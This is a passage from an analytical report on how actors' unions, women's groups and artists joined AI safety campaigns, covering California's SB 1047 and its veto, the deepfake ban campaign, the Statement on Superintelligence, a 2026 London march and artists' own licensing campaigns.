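SB 1047 gave labor a small role. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and some of the group's 14 members had to come from unions of affected workers. The group also had to recommend ways to prioritize the state's existing public workforce. These provisions depended on the Legislature later funding them. The bill reserved no seat for labor on the Board of Frontier Models, the nine-member body that was to approve the rules for dangerous models.

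### The coalition before the actors joined

In California, a bill's sponsors are the advocacy groups that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety), Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group. The first two were by then campaigning against catastrophic risk, but the third had other reasons for sponsoring the bill. In that group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, complained that "Big Tech" had put profits over the public interest for decades. She praised CalCompute as a public option for AI development, and wanted to stop a handful of chief executives from deciding what was safe for everyone else. She did not mention unions, though a union leader could have made much the same arguments.

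The June analysis lists 36 registered supporters besides the sponsors, most of them AI safety research groups, student alignment clubs, technology start-ups and investors. The only union is SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, which represents many public employees and care workers. This large union supported the bill three months before the actors did but got much less attention.

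The committee staff's analysis made the bill's purpose clear. It opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that loss of control over AI could result in human extinction. The staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and said that risk assessments were the least Californians should expect from the industry.

OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters against SB 1047, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also wanted Newsom to veto it. Opponents mainly argued that the bill would drive companies out of California, hurt open-source developers and regulate an area that should be left to Congress. Anthropic, after winning amendments, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the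 bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Newsom then had until September 30 to decide.

### The union's letter of September 9

Variety reported that SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate while the bill was in the Legislature. On September 9, Shane Gusman, its lobbyist in Sacramento, wrote to Newsom urging him to sign. The next day, the union used social media to ask its 160,000 members to support the bill.

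Gusman wrote that people had used AI to create fake nude and pornographic images of SAG-AFTRA members. He said that policymakers had "a responsibility to step in and protect our members and the public", and called SB 1047 "a measured first step to get us there". The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he also explained that the bill would make developers test for disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and bioweapons development. So the union understood the bill it was endorsing, but someone who read only the passage about fake nudes would probably have misunderstood it.

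Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, told Variety that the union endorsed SB 1047 because "we have experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". He liked that the bill targeted only the very powerful and expensive systems that could cause problems on a mass scale. "Why not regulate at that level?" he asked, and he suggested building in some basic safety protocols now.

He seems to reason that actors suffered from one kind of AI misuse before the law caught up with it, and don't want lawmakers to repeat the mistake with something worse. That is a decent argument against waiting, but it doesn't show how likely the worse harm is, because a flood of fake pictures is poor evidence about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. For evidence of that risk, the union had to rely on the scientists and company employees who already supported the bill.

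Variety noted that before SB 1047, SAG-AFTRA had never taken a stand on AI's wider risks outside entertainment. The 18 other state and federal bills on its 2024 list of AI legislation were mainly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. The other Hollywood unions did not follow SAG-AFTRA in backing the bill. The writers, who had also gone on strike in 2023, had as much reason as the actors to distrust AI companies, so a grievance over AI was not enough to bring a union into the campaign.

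The National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organization in the United States, and Fund Her, a committee that helps elect progressive women, wrote to Newsom at about the same time. Like the actors, NOW had previously worked on nonconsensual deepfakes. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. This is probably the simplest explanation for why groups with such different complaints supported the same bill. Someone who wants to establish that the state can regulate AI companies at all may not care much which harm the first big law addresses.

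### The artists' letter

On September 24, Artists for Safe AI published an open letter to Newsom signed by more than 125 people in film, television and music, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Mark Hamill. Fran Drescher, then SAG-AFTRA's president, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, also signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). So did the union's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and twelve members of its national board, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

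The artists avoided the weak point in the union's letter. They thanked Newsom for two new laws on digital replicas, then wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". As evidence, they cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies warned about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

The artists were also answering an official of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, who had said in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that California was legislating on "science fiction fantasies" and had compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. The artists replied that grave threats from AI used to be science fiction "but not anymore". Some of them knew that making science fiction for a living made them slightly awkward messengers for this claim.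 After the veto, Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt began a joint essay, *Governor Newsom’s Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, by conceding that Terminator and Ultron are still fantasy.

The supporters held different views of AI. The comedian Adam Conover said in a video for the campaign that "a lot of what you hear about the robot uprising is fluff". He backed the bill anyway because he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. Sean Astin, an actor and SAG-AFTRA board member, sent Newsom his own letter arguing that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate the largest models. Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, called actors "the canaries in the coal mine". He also said he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails on it.

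People with different views of AI risk could all support SB 1047 because it required so little. Conover could support safety testing without believing that AI might escape human control, but PauseAI's demand to halt frontier development makes much less sense to someone who thinks the danger is mostly hype.

### Who approached whom

It is unclear who first raised SB 1047 with SAG-AFTRA. The Verge obtained the letters from the union and the two women's groups together and published them on September 11. The three organizations wrote within days of one another and their letters reached the same reporter, which looks like a coordinated campaign, but The Verge did not report who coordinated it.

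An unnamed person "in contact with the celebrities" told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the artists' letter, and that many of them had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections. The Verge took the authorship as a sign of genuine enthusiasm, and it may well have been. But the source was plainly sympathetic, somebody was at least acting as a go-between, and the story would be useful to anyone who wanted to avoid the impression that lobbyists had written the letter for the actors.

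By the end of September the two sides were working together openly. In their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, offered reporters interviews with Joely Fisher, Astin, George, Ruffalo and the actor Frances Fisher, another member of the union's board. Reporters were to arrange these through a contact at the Center for AI Safety, so the Center was handling press requests for union leaders by September 29. This doesn't show who had first contacted whom at the beginning of the month.

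Economic Security California Action would have been the natural link to organized labor because its complaints about corporate power were so close to labor's, but no document shows it recruiting a union. The only sign of union influence on the bill is in the CalCompute provisions. In June, the plan was for the Department of Technology to hire consultants, including people from national laboratories, universities and "relevant professional associations". By late August, the bill had a consortium with places for labor organizations and a request to prioritize public workers. SEIU California had registered its support by then, and these are the kinds of changes a union of public employees would ask for. Union influence is an inference from the timing, however, and Wiener may have added the changes without anyone asking.

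The sponsors' statement lists more union supporters than the June list: SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. SEIU's registration in June and SAG-AFTRA's letter confirm the first two. The sponsors gave no date, quotation or reason for the other three, none of which had registered support by June. They may have sent letters late in the summer, as SAG-AFTRA did. But their listing is weak evidence that grocery clerks or ironworkers had formed a view on catastrophic risk, and the federation's support could have ranged from active lobbying to signing at a friendly affiliate's request.

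### Four bills on the governor's desk

SB 1047 was one of several AI bills the Legislature sent to Newsom that summer. SAG-AFTRA cared about at least four of them, some more than others.

| Bill | What it does | What SAG-AFTRA did | What Newsom did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | Bars contract terms that let a digital replica do a performer's work, unless the contract describes the uses reasonably specifically and a lawyer or union represented the performer | Sponsored it | Signed it on September 17 |
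| AB 1836 | Bars digital replicas of dead people's voices or likenesses without consent from their estates | Sponsored it and testified | Signed it on September 17 |
| AB 2013 | Makes AI developers disclose whether they train on copyrighted work | Joined a coalition letter on September 24 | Signed it |
| SB 1047 | Makes developers of the largest models take precautions against critical harms | Wrote to Newsom after the Legislature had passed it | Vetoed it on September 29 |

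Screen Daily reported that the union had sponsored the two replica bills. AB 2602 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 1, and Crabtree-Ireland called it "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The bill wrote into law a consent rule very similar to the one in the 2023 contract and extended it to non-union performers. Jodi Long, a vice president of the union, testified for AB 1836 before a Senate committee. Joely Fisher lobbied the governor's office, and SAG-AFTRA credited her with helping to secure Newsom's approval.

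The union did much less for SB 1047. It sent a letter and appealed to members on social media, and its leaders signed the artists' letter. A union has every right to put its members' own problems first, but Newsom could see that it had put less effort into this bill.

None of the four bills directly addressed the fake nudes that Gusman had complained about. AB 2602 is about contracts, and people who make fake pornography of a living actor rarely have a contract with her. AB 1836 is about people who have died, and AB 2013 is about training data.

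AB 2013 is the most useful comparison with SB 1047 because it also applied to AI developers that had never hired an actor. The Concept Art Association was one of its main supporters. The law does not require developers to disclose everything in a training dataset or pay for the copyrighted parts. "It's very general, but it's a start," the association's advocate Deana Igelsrud told Variety. SAG-AFTRA was part of the coalition that asked Newsom to sign it, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024). By signing it, Newsom showed that he was willing to regulate developers directly, at least when compliance required little more than paperwork.

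Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, with Drescher at his side. Drescher thanked him and said that AI threatened workers "in all fields, in all industries everywhere". A week later, The Verge's unnamed source said that some of the celebrities felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had celebrated the replica bills to make people think he had signed everything the actors wanted, and that he would then veto SB 1047, which several of them called "the big one". The source added that others still trusted him.

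The suspicion is understandable but a little unfair to Newsom. The replica bills were the union's priorities, and he could hardly be blamed for signing them in public. But the ceremony did give him political cover, because he had already done Hollywood a large and visible favor by the time he decided on SB 1047, which much of Silicon Valley hated.

### The veto

Newsom had hinted at his decision at a technology conference in mid-September, where he said he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and wanted California to keep its dominance in AI. He distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and added, "I can't solve for everything." At about the same time, he told the Los Angeles Times that he was undecided and that his decision on bills like this one could depend on how persuasive the last caller had been.

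His official reasons are in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, to make critical decisions or to handle sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI was heading.

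Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also announced that he would consult AI experts about safeguards.

Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He has a point, because if small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to cover more models, which would have made the industry even angrier. Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised these objections while there was still time to amend the bill. Still, a threshold of $100 million in computing costs is a crude measure of danger, and it was reasonable to ask what happens when cheaper models can do the same things.

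Bennett, the union's lawyer, liked the bill because it didn't apply to small developers or ordinary software. Governor Newsom vetoed it partly for that reason.

In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 did not account for how people use AI. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar objection in June, saying that the bill regulated the technology and not its high-risk applications. Unions had been saying something fairly close to this since the Bletchley letter. An employer can fire people by algorithm with a small, cheap model, so a labor leader could have agreed with that part of the veto message.

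SAG-AFTRA's argument may also have made the veto a little easier. Newsom wrote that the Legislature had sent him "thoughtful proposals" on deepfakes, misinformation and disruptions in the workforce, and that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in 30 days on "specific, known risks". If the actors were worried about deepfakes, he could say he was dealing with them. He couldn't answer the artists' letter that way, because its signatories had said plainly that they were asking for something else.

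### What the endorsements achieved

The endorsements did not persuade Newsom to sign the bill, and they came too late to affect anything else, because both houses had voted by September 9 and nobody could amend the text. If SAG-AFTRA had joined in the spring, when SEIU California was probably the only union involved, it could have asked for something in return, perhaps a rule on likeness or a seat on the board. It might also have given nervous Los Angeles legislators a reason to defend the bill, though the bill passed comfortably without it.

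The actors also attached no political consequences to a veto. Many of the signatories were prominent Democrats who had supported Newsom against a recall attempt in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The signatories reproached him fairly gently, writing "We voted for you" and adding that they wanted to go on believing he would stand up for everyone. The state's labor federation was much blunter with him in 2026.

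Without Hollywood's support, SB 1047 might have drawn less public attention before Governor Newsom vetoed it. The sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and said more than 180 artists had eventually signed up. They did not say how many of the calls came from people who had heard about the bill from an actor. Newsom mentioned neither the artists nor the union in his veto message.

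The advocates still gained a broader coalition. In June their public supporters were mostly people who worked on AI safety or ran technology companies, the kind of narrow group that critics had complained about in 2023. By the end of September their supporters also included actors, service workers and the country's largest feminist organization, so it was harder for companies to dismiss them as a clique of computer scientists. Wiener said after the veto that people "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" had found their voice on AI safety.

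Safety advocates soon made use of the actors' fame. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to publicly express disappointment at the veto so that politicians would take it into account on future bills. It suggested sharing posts by Gordon-Levitt and Ruffalo, and by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53.

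SAG-AFTRA stayed on good terms with Governor Newsom. In October 2025 he signed SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, and the union thanked him for it (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*). The union's new president, Sean Astin, had sent Newsom a personal letter in 2024 asking him to sign SB 1047.

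## Campaigns with artists and writers: deepfakes, superintelligence and street protests

Before SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, it had already endorsed a campaign about deepfakes run by AI safety advocates. In 2025, safety advocates collected actors' and musicians' signatures for a ban on superintelligence, and in 2026 they marched through London with illustrators. Artists also ran their own campaigns, mostly about permission and payment, in which safety groups had no visible part.

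### The campaign against deepfakes

The Future of Life Institute launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists SAG-AFTRA and the Artist Rights Alliance, a nonprofit for musicians, among the supporters, along with the women's organization NOW, Encode Justice and the children's charity Plan International. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* claims that ControlAI "spearheaded" the coalition. Either way, safety advocates started the campaign and brought in the others, whom ControlAI describes as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere".

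The campaigners wanted the law to cover the whole deepfake supply chain. It would be a crime to create or spread deepfakes, and victims could sue developers who had neglected to take precautions. A few companies make the models, while billions of people can use them to fake someone's face or voice, so the companies are easier to police. The proposal appealed to performers because a union contract binds only the studios that sign it. It probably appealed to safety advocates because a law that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models would be a useful precedent if someone used a model to make a bioweapon. Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the institute, linked deepfakes to catastrophic risk in an opinion piece for The Hill headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe".

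Safety groups also supported an open letter on deepfakes that month. The Center for AI Safety helped to prepare or promote it, and the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI promoted it by email, according to PR Newswire's *More than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter*.

The Artist Rights Alliance and the singer Annie Lennox joined the campaign in August. The alliance had published its own letter in April, in which more than 200 musicians, including Nicki Minaj and Smokey Robinson, asked technology companies to stop using AI to infringe on their work (Fortune, 2024). Cumming (2024), in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*, quotes Lennox, who wanted to hold companies accountable if their models made sexual abuse possible. The alliance's director, Jen Jacobsen, asked for clear rules on "nonconsensual and unlicensed AI images, audio, and video".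 The word "unlicensed" implies that she did not object to replicas that musicians had agreed to and been paid for.

Cumming's August 2 announcement lists SAG-AFTRA and NOW as members of the coalition. They were therefore in it with safety advocates at least five weeks before both wrote to Newsom about SB 1047. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, was also a member. This shared membership plausibly explains why the letters arrived together, though it doesn't prove who asked for them.

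The campaign had less to offer illustrators and writers. ControlAI defined a deepfake as AI-made media of a real person that a reasonable viewer would take for real. Copying an illustrator's style does not fake a person's likeness, so the ban would not have covered programs that do it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* includes the sentence "Most AI generated media is beneficial and innocuous", which many illustrators would have refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute names no organization of illustrators or authors among the supporters.

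ControlAI ended its campaign in June 2024 with the backing of 64 British legislators, a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament and draft bills for Britain and the United States, but no law had passed. SAG-AFTRA later focused on the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people control over their own voice and likeness. The union's open letter for the bill drew more than 16,000 signatures, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*.

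### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on it the same day. Its signatories call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The prohibition would also need "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence before anyone could lift it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

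Unlike the six-month pause that the institute requested in 2023, the prohibition has no end date, but it is narrower, because developers could keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", though he is right that it would end if the conditions were met.

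The signatories include the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry, the musicians will.i.am, Kate Bush and Grimes, and Daniel Kwan, co-director of the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also lists the historian and author Yuval Noah Harari. The number of signatories grew from about 1,500 when TheWrap published *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* to over 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

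The artists signed as individuals. Hardin names scientists, clergy, royalty and a retired admiral, but no union or artists' association. SAG-AFTRA had been willing to endorse safety precautions for the largest models and a ban on deepfakes, but there is no sign that it endorsed what the artists signed.

Fry argued, as any safety advocate might, that superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Gordon-Levitt gave different reasons in a video about the statement. He said that technology companies wanted a product that would imitate a friend or lover, "seduce your kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", because that would make the most money. A month earlier he had attacked Meta in The New York Times over chatbots that became intimate with children. None of this requires superintelligence, and the prohibition would not have applied to Meta's chatbots,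 which already existed.

He came closer to the institute's position when he asked why companies could not build one AI tool to cure diseases and another for national security instead of "one big product that does everything". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, likewise contrasted useful tools with AI "designed to replace people". This distinction looks like the strongest common ground in any of these campaigns. An actor can want AI that removes a microphone from a shot but object to AI that acts. Someone who fears extinction can likewise object to AI that runs a laboratory while wanting AI that studies proteins.

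The statement also accommodates people with other worries. The list of dangers in its preamble begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with extinction, much the same order as on PauseAI's page about job loss. The condition about public buy-in also gives a role to people who aren't scientists, such as Kate Bush, who can say whether they want a superintelligent system even if they have no view on whether researchers can control it.

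Signing a letter takes little effort, though. The artists who wrote to Newsom in 2024 asked him to sign a specific bill by a deadline. The 2025 signatories addressed no particular legislature and had nobody to hold to account if nothing happened.

### The London march

On February 28, 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group, and Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies (groups of ordinary people who meet to decide a public question). Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on technology companies to pay for mental health programs, also took part.

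According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, founded Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. The group says on its website that it doesn't want to switch off AI, only to stop "a handful of AI billionaires" from making decisions for everyone else. It also mentions the possibility of AI going rogue, but most of its complaints are about present harms.

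The march's official demand, which came from PauseAI, was for the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause on advanced AI development in principle. PauseAI's announcement defined such support as agreeing to stop if every other company and country stopped at the same time and independent auditors verified that they had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support this, so the organizers were mainly addressing Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

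Transformer estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the indoor discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers, and Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reported a couple of hundred. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a first-person account, describes marching with "thousands", far more than any other account reported. PauseAI called it the largest protest to focus specifically on AI, which excludes the much larger Hollywood strikes because they were also about pay. Still, the march was much larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which drew only a few dozen people.

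The speakers included Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, who had worked in the AI industry for twelve years before he quit over its dangers. His colleague Irina Tavera talked about autonomous weapons and compared AI with nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher from York, complained about the electricity that new data centers would need. Transformer and Real Media name no speaker from a union or an artists' organization.

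There were artists in the crowd, including three authors and illustrators of picture books who had come together. One told Transformer that many people in their community were very worried because "AI is just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". She had spent six hours making a flag with the words "AI is the thief of everything". Another spoke of the "crushing of creativity" and what it would do to humanity. A musician called Andy suggested a licensing scheme instead of an outright ban. The authorities would issue permits to use AI only for legitimate purposes, which is different from charging a fee for training on his songs.

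None of the four is quoted as asking for a pause on frontier models. A fifth creative worker, who needs technology for her job, wrote in Extinction Rebellion's account that the marchers were "asking for a pause" and were not against technology. Five people are too few to generalize from, but they show that creative workers came to the same march wanting different things.

The day ended in a Bloomsbury church hall, where people sat at tables and discussed their worries and what to do about them. At one table, three people mainly feared extinction, while three others had different main concerns. People at another table said they could all agree on a right to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

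### Does a broad church blur the message?

Fournes told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Holly Elmore had argued for this sort of coalition in the United States. She runs PauseAI US, an independent organization that did not organize the London march. Someone who doubted that AI would cause extinction, but worried about plagiarism and job loss, asked how her movement hoped to appeal to people like him. She replied that it was for anyone who wanted to pause the training of frontier models, whatever their reason. Its members included artists angry about copyright, individual SAG-AFTRA members who wanted to protect their digital identities, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. Elmore mainly fears extinction, but she thinks people who worry about it have no reason to quarrel with people who worry about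 present harms, since both groups would benefit if nobody built more powerful models.

Calling for a pause lets people cooperate without first agreeing about the danger. But it assumes that each of them would benefit from a pause, which is doubtful for many artists. An image generator already trained on an illustrator's drawings would keep working during a pause.

Some safety advocates dislike the approach for the opposite reason. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a man who expects superintelligence to kill everyone described his first protest. He liked Fournes's speech and some of the chants, but he felt that the march had become a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" in which complaints about monopolies and nuclear power obscured the risk of extinction. He didn't join the chant of "Stop the slop!" because slop was "not what I'm worried about". He thought he might march with PauseAI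 again, but probably not alongside another group he disliked.

Like him, a marcher from the other camp believed the opposing side had set the tone. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono reported hearing "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers" and too much "doomer" talk about how transformative the technology would be, and called this the "worst possible popular front".

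A full-time PauseAI volunteer who replied to the first marcher was much happier, because the crowd had grown and, in his words, the "dilution cost was low". He also thought that people who worry about losing power over their lives could easily come to worry about extinction.

The two groups' shares of the crowd are uncertain. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's review of its own work, they turned out in equal numbers. Another participant guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug brought three people for every one from PauseAI. If that is right, PauseAI alone would have had about 75 of the 300 marchers, still a good turnout by its earlier standards, but reporters would have been less likely to come. The review mentions coverage in The Wall Street Journal, The Independent and MIT Technology Review. By these estimates, PauseAI gave up control of most of the speeches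 and got a crowd two to four times as large as it could have raised by itself. That seems a good trade for a group that wants to show politicians that voters care, at least while the numbers are this small.

PauseAI UK wants to draw the larger crowd without changing its message. In the review, it describes itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI, not current harms, and calls concern over jobs "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". It admits to "large short-term incentives to water down our demands and message", but relies on its name to prevent that, since nobody can join PauseAI without noticing what it wants. The name does protect PauseAI's demand, but illustrators could still reasonably feel that the group is using their concerns to advance a different cause.

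### Campaigns that artists ran for themselves

Artists have joined in much larger numbers when they ran their own campaigns. On October 22, 2024, exactly a year before the superintelligence statement, thousands of them published a statement against using creative work to train AI without a license. The Day's *AI protest by 10,500 creative leaders* names Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer and former AI executive, as the statement's organizer. The signatories included musicians from ABBA, Radiohead and the Cure, and Fortune (2024) also lists the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actors Julianne Moore and Kevin Bacon. There is no sign that a safety group helped. The demand was also much easier for artists to agree on, since it concerned their own property.

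The Human Artistry Campaign began in March 2023, before any of the joint campaigns. SAG-AFTRA says it was one of the founders and made sure the principles covered voice and likeness as well as copyright. According to TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*, the campaign wants developers to be open about their algorithms and to train on copyrighted work only if the owner has opted in. It isn't opposed to technology companies in general, and it admitted BandLab Technologies, a music software company, as a member and said it looked forward to more companies joining. Safety groups do not appear to have had any role in the campaign.

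Eighteen artists founded the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025, including Kwan, Gordon-Levitt, the producer Jonathan Wang and the actor Natasha Lyonne. The Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft* lists "transparency, consent and compensation" as the first of the coalition's four pillars. The coalition wants an advisory committee to write standards for the whole film industry, with protections for artists "if and when AI is used". Two months before the coalition began, Kwan and Gordon-Levitt had signed the superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition. The two positions are compatible, because a studio can follow good rules on today's AI tools while governments forbid a much more powerful kind. Despite the shared names, there is no evidence that the Future of Life Institute or any other safety group helped to set up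 the coalition.

Campaigns outside the United States have made similar demands. Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026) describes how MEAA, Australia's media and arts union, campaigned under the slogan #PayUp against companies that use people's likenesses without consent or compensation. In Britain, the Make it Fair campaign asked the government to guarantee that AI companies pay for creative work. According to a statement published by the British Copyright Council, this would "ensure a sustainable future for both AI and the creative industries".

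IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* groups Pull the Plug, ControlAI and a campaign called Stealing Isn't Innovation into one "anti-AI movement". The label is misleading because Stealing Isn't Innovation asks for licensing agreements, which would supply AI companies with what they need.

### What licensing can and cannot settle

The campaigns differ most in whether an AI company could satisfy them by paying.

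| Campaign | Who ran it | Who joined | Main demand | Would paid licensing satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to Ban Deepfakes (2024) | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | SAG-AFTRA, Artist Rights Alliance, women's groups | Penalties for making deepfakes, and liability for developers | Only for replicas that the person has agreed to |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Future of Life Institute | Individual actors, musicians and writers | A prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public wants it | No |
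| London march (2026) | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble | Individual illustrators and musicians | Public support from AI companies' heads for a pause in principle | No |
| Statement on AI training (2024) | Ed Newton-Rex | Over 10,500 creative workers | No training on creative work without a license | Yes |
| Human Artistry Campaign (from 2023) | Artists' groups, unions and record companies | BandLab Technologies and others | Consent, openness and payment | Largely |
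| Creators Coalition on AI (from 2025) | Eighteen artists | The coalition hopes for the whole film industry | Consent and payment, plus industry standards | In part |

A developer that has paid for a license can then train larger models. Major record companies that used to fight AI start-ups already supply them with recordings for training. The record company often owns the recording, so it may be able to license it for training even if the singer would have refused.

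Paying novelists would not make a dangerous model any safer, so compensation cannot replace a pause. The illustrators at King's Cross would still need to be paid if there were a pause.

This division is a little too neat, because consent is more than payment. A right to consent includes the right to refuse, and the woman who made the flag did not sound as if she was negotiating a fee. Artists' groups also raise problems that licensing cannot fix. MEAA warns of mass job losses and of a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. An illustrator can lose her next commission to a model trained entirely on licensed drawings just as easily as to one trained on stolen drawings, though with licensing she would get a fee, possibly a small one.

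The artists' complaint goes well beyond their usual demand for licensing. They ask for licensing because copyright law gives them a claim to it, and courts and legislators know how to handle such claims. No law gives an illustrator a right not to be replaced. Safety advocates who want artists as lasting allies would probably do better to address replacement than to repeat the charge of "theft", since a developer can resolve that charge by paying for licenses.

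### Would the cost of licensing slow developers down?

One reply is that a successful campaign for licensing would also give safety advocates part of what they want, because developers would build new models more slowly if they had to find, ask and pay millions of rights holders. For roughly this reason, some advocates have proposed helping artists restrict the data that AI companies can use.

How much licensing would slow AI developers depends on the terms. In an invented example, a developer spends $2 billion on each new model and must license a million books at $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. If it must pay again for every model, each one costs 50 percent more, and it might well build fewer. If one payment covers five models, the books add $200 million, or 10 percent, to the cost of each, which would hardly slow a company racing its rivals. A royalty on sales would slow development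 even less, because the developer would pay it only after the model was built and earning money.

The costs would also fall most heavily on programs that make songs and pictures and on small companies, whereas safety advocates mainly fear systems that can write software, do AI research or help someone make a weapon. A laboratory could probably leave every song and painting out of its training data and still build such a system. Books and journalism would be harder to do without, so authors and newspapers have more leverage than illustrators do.

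Refusal would delay developers more than fees would. If many authors refused, and courts ordered developers to retrain their models without the disputed books, the delay might last months, possibly as long as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. But the institute wanted governments and laboratories to spend those months on safety rules, and a developer retraining a model without certain novels has no reason to do that. The delay would end when the new data was ready, whether or not anyone had learned to control the retrained model.

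Licensing might even make a pause harder to win. An illustrator who receives quarterly royalties from AI companies would lose money if the next model never came out, which gives her a financial reason to oppose a halt that an unpaid illustrator doesn't have. Record companies that supply AI start-ups are already in this position. Some of Kwan and Gordon-Levitt's colleagues may become less interested in prohibiting superintelligence if the Creators Coalition gets them paid.

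## Laws after SB 1047: model safety and workplace rules

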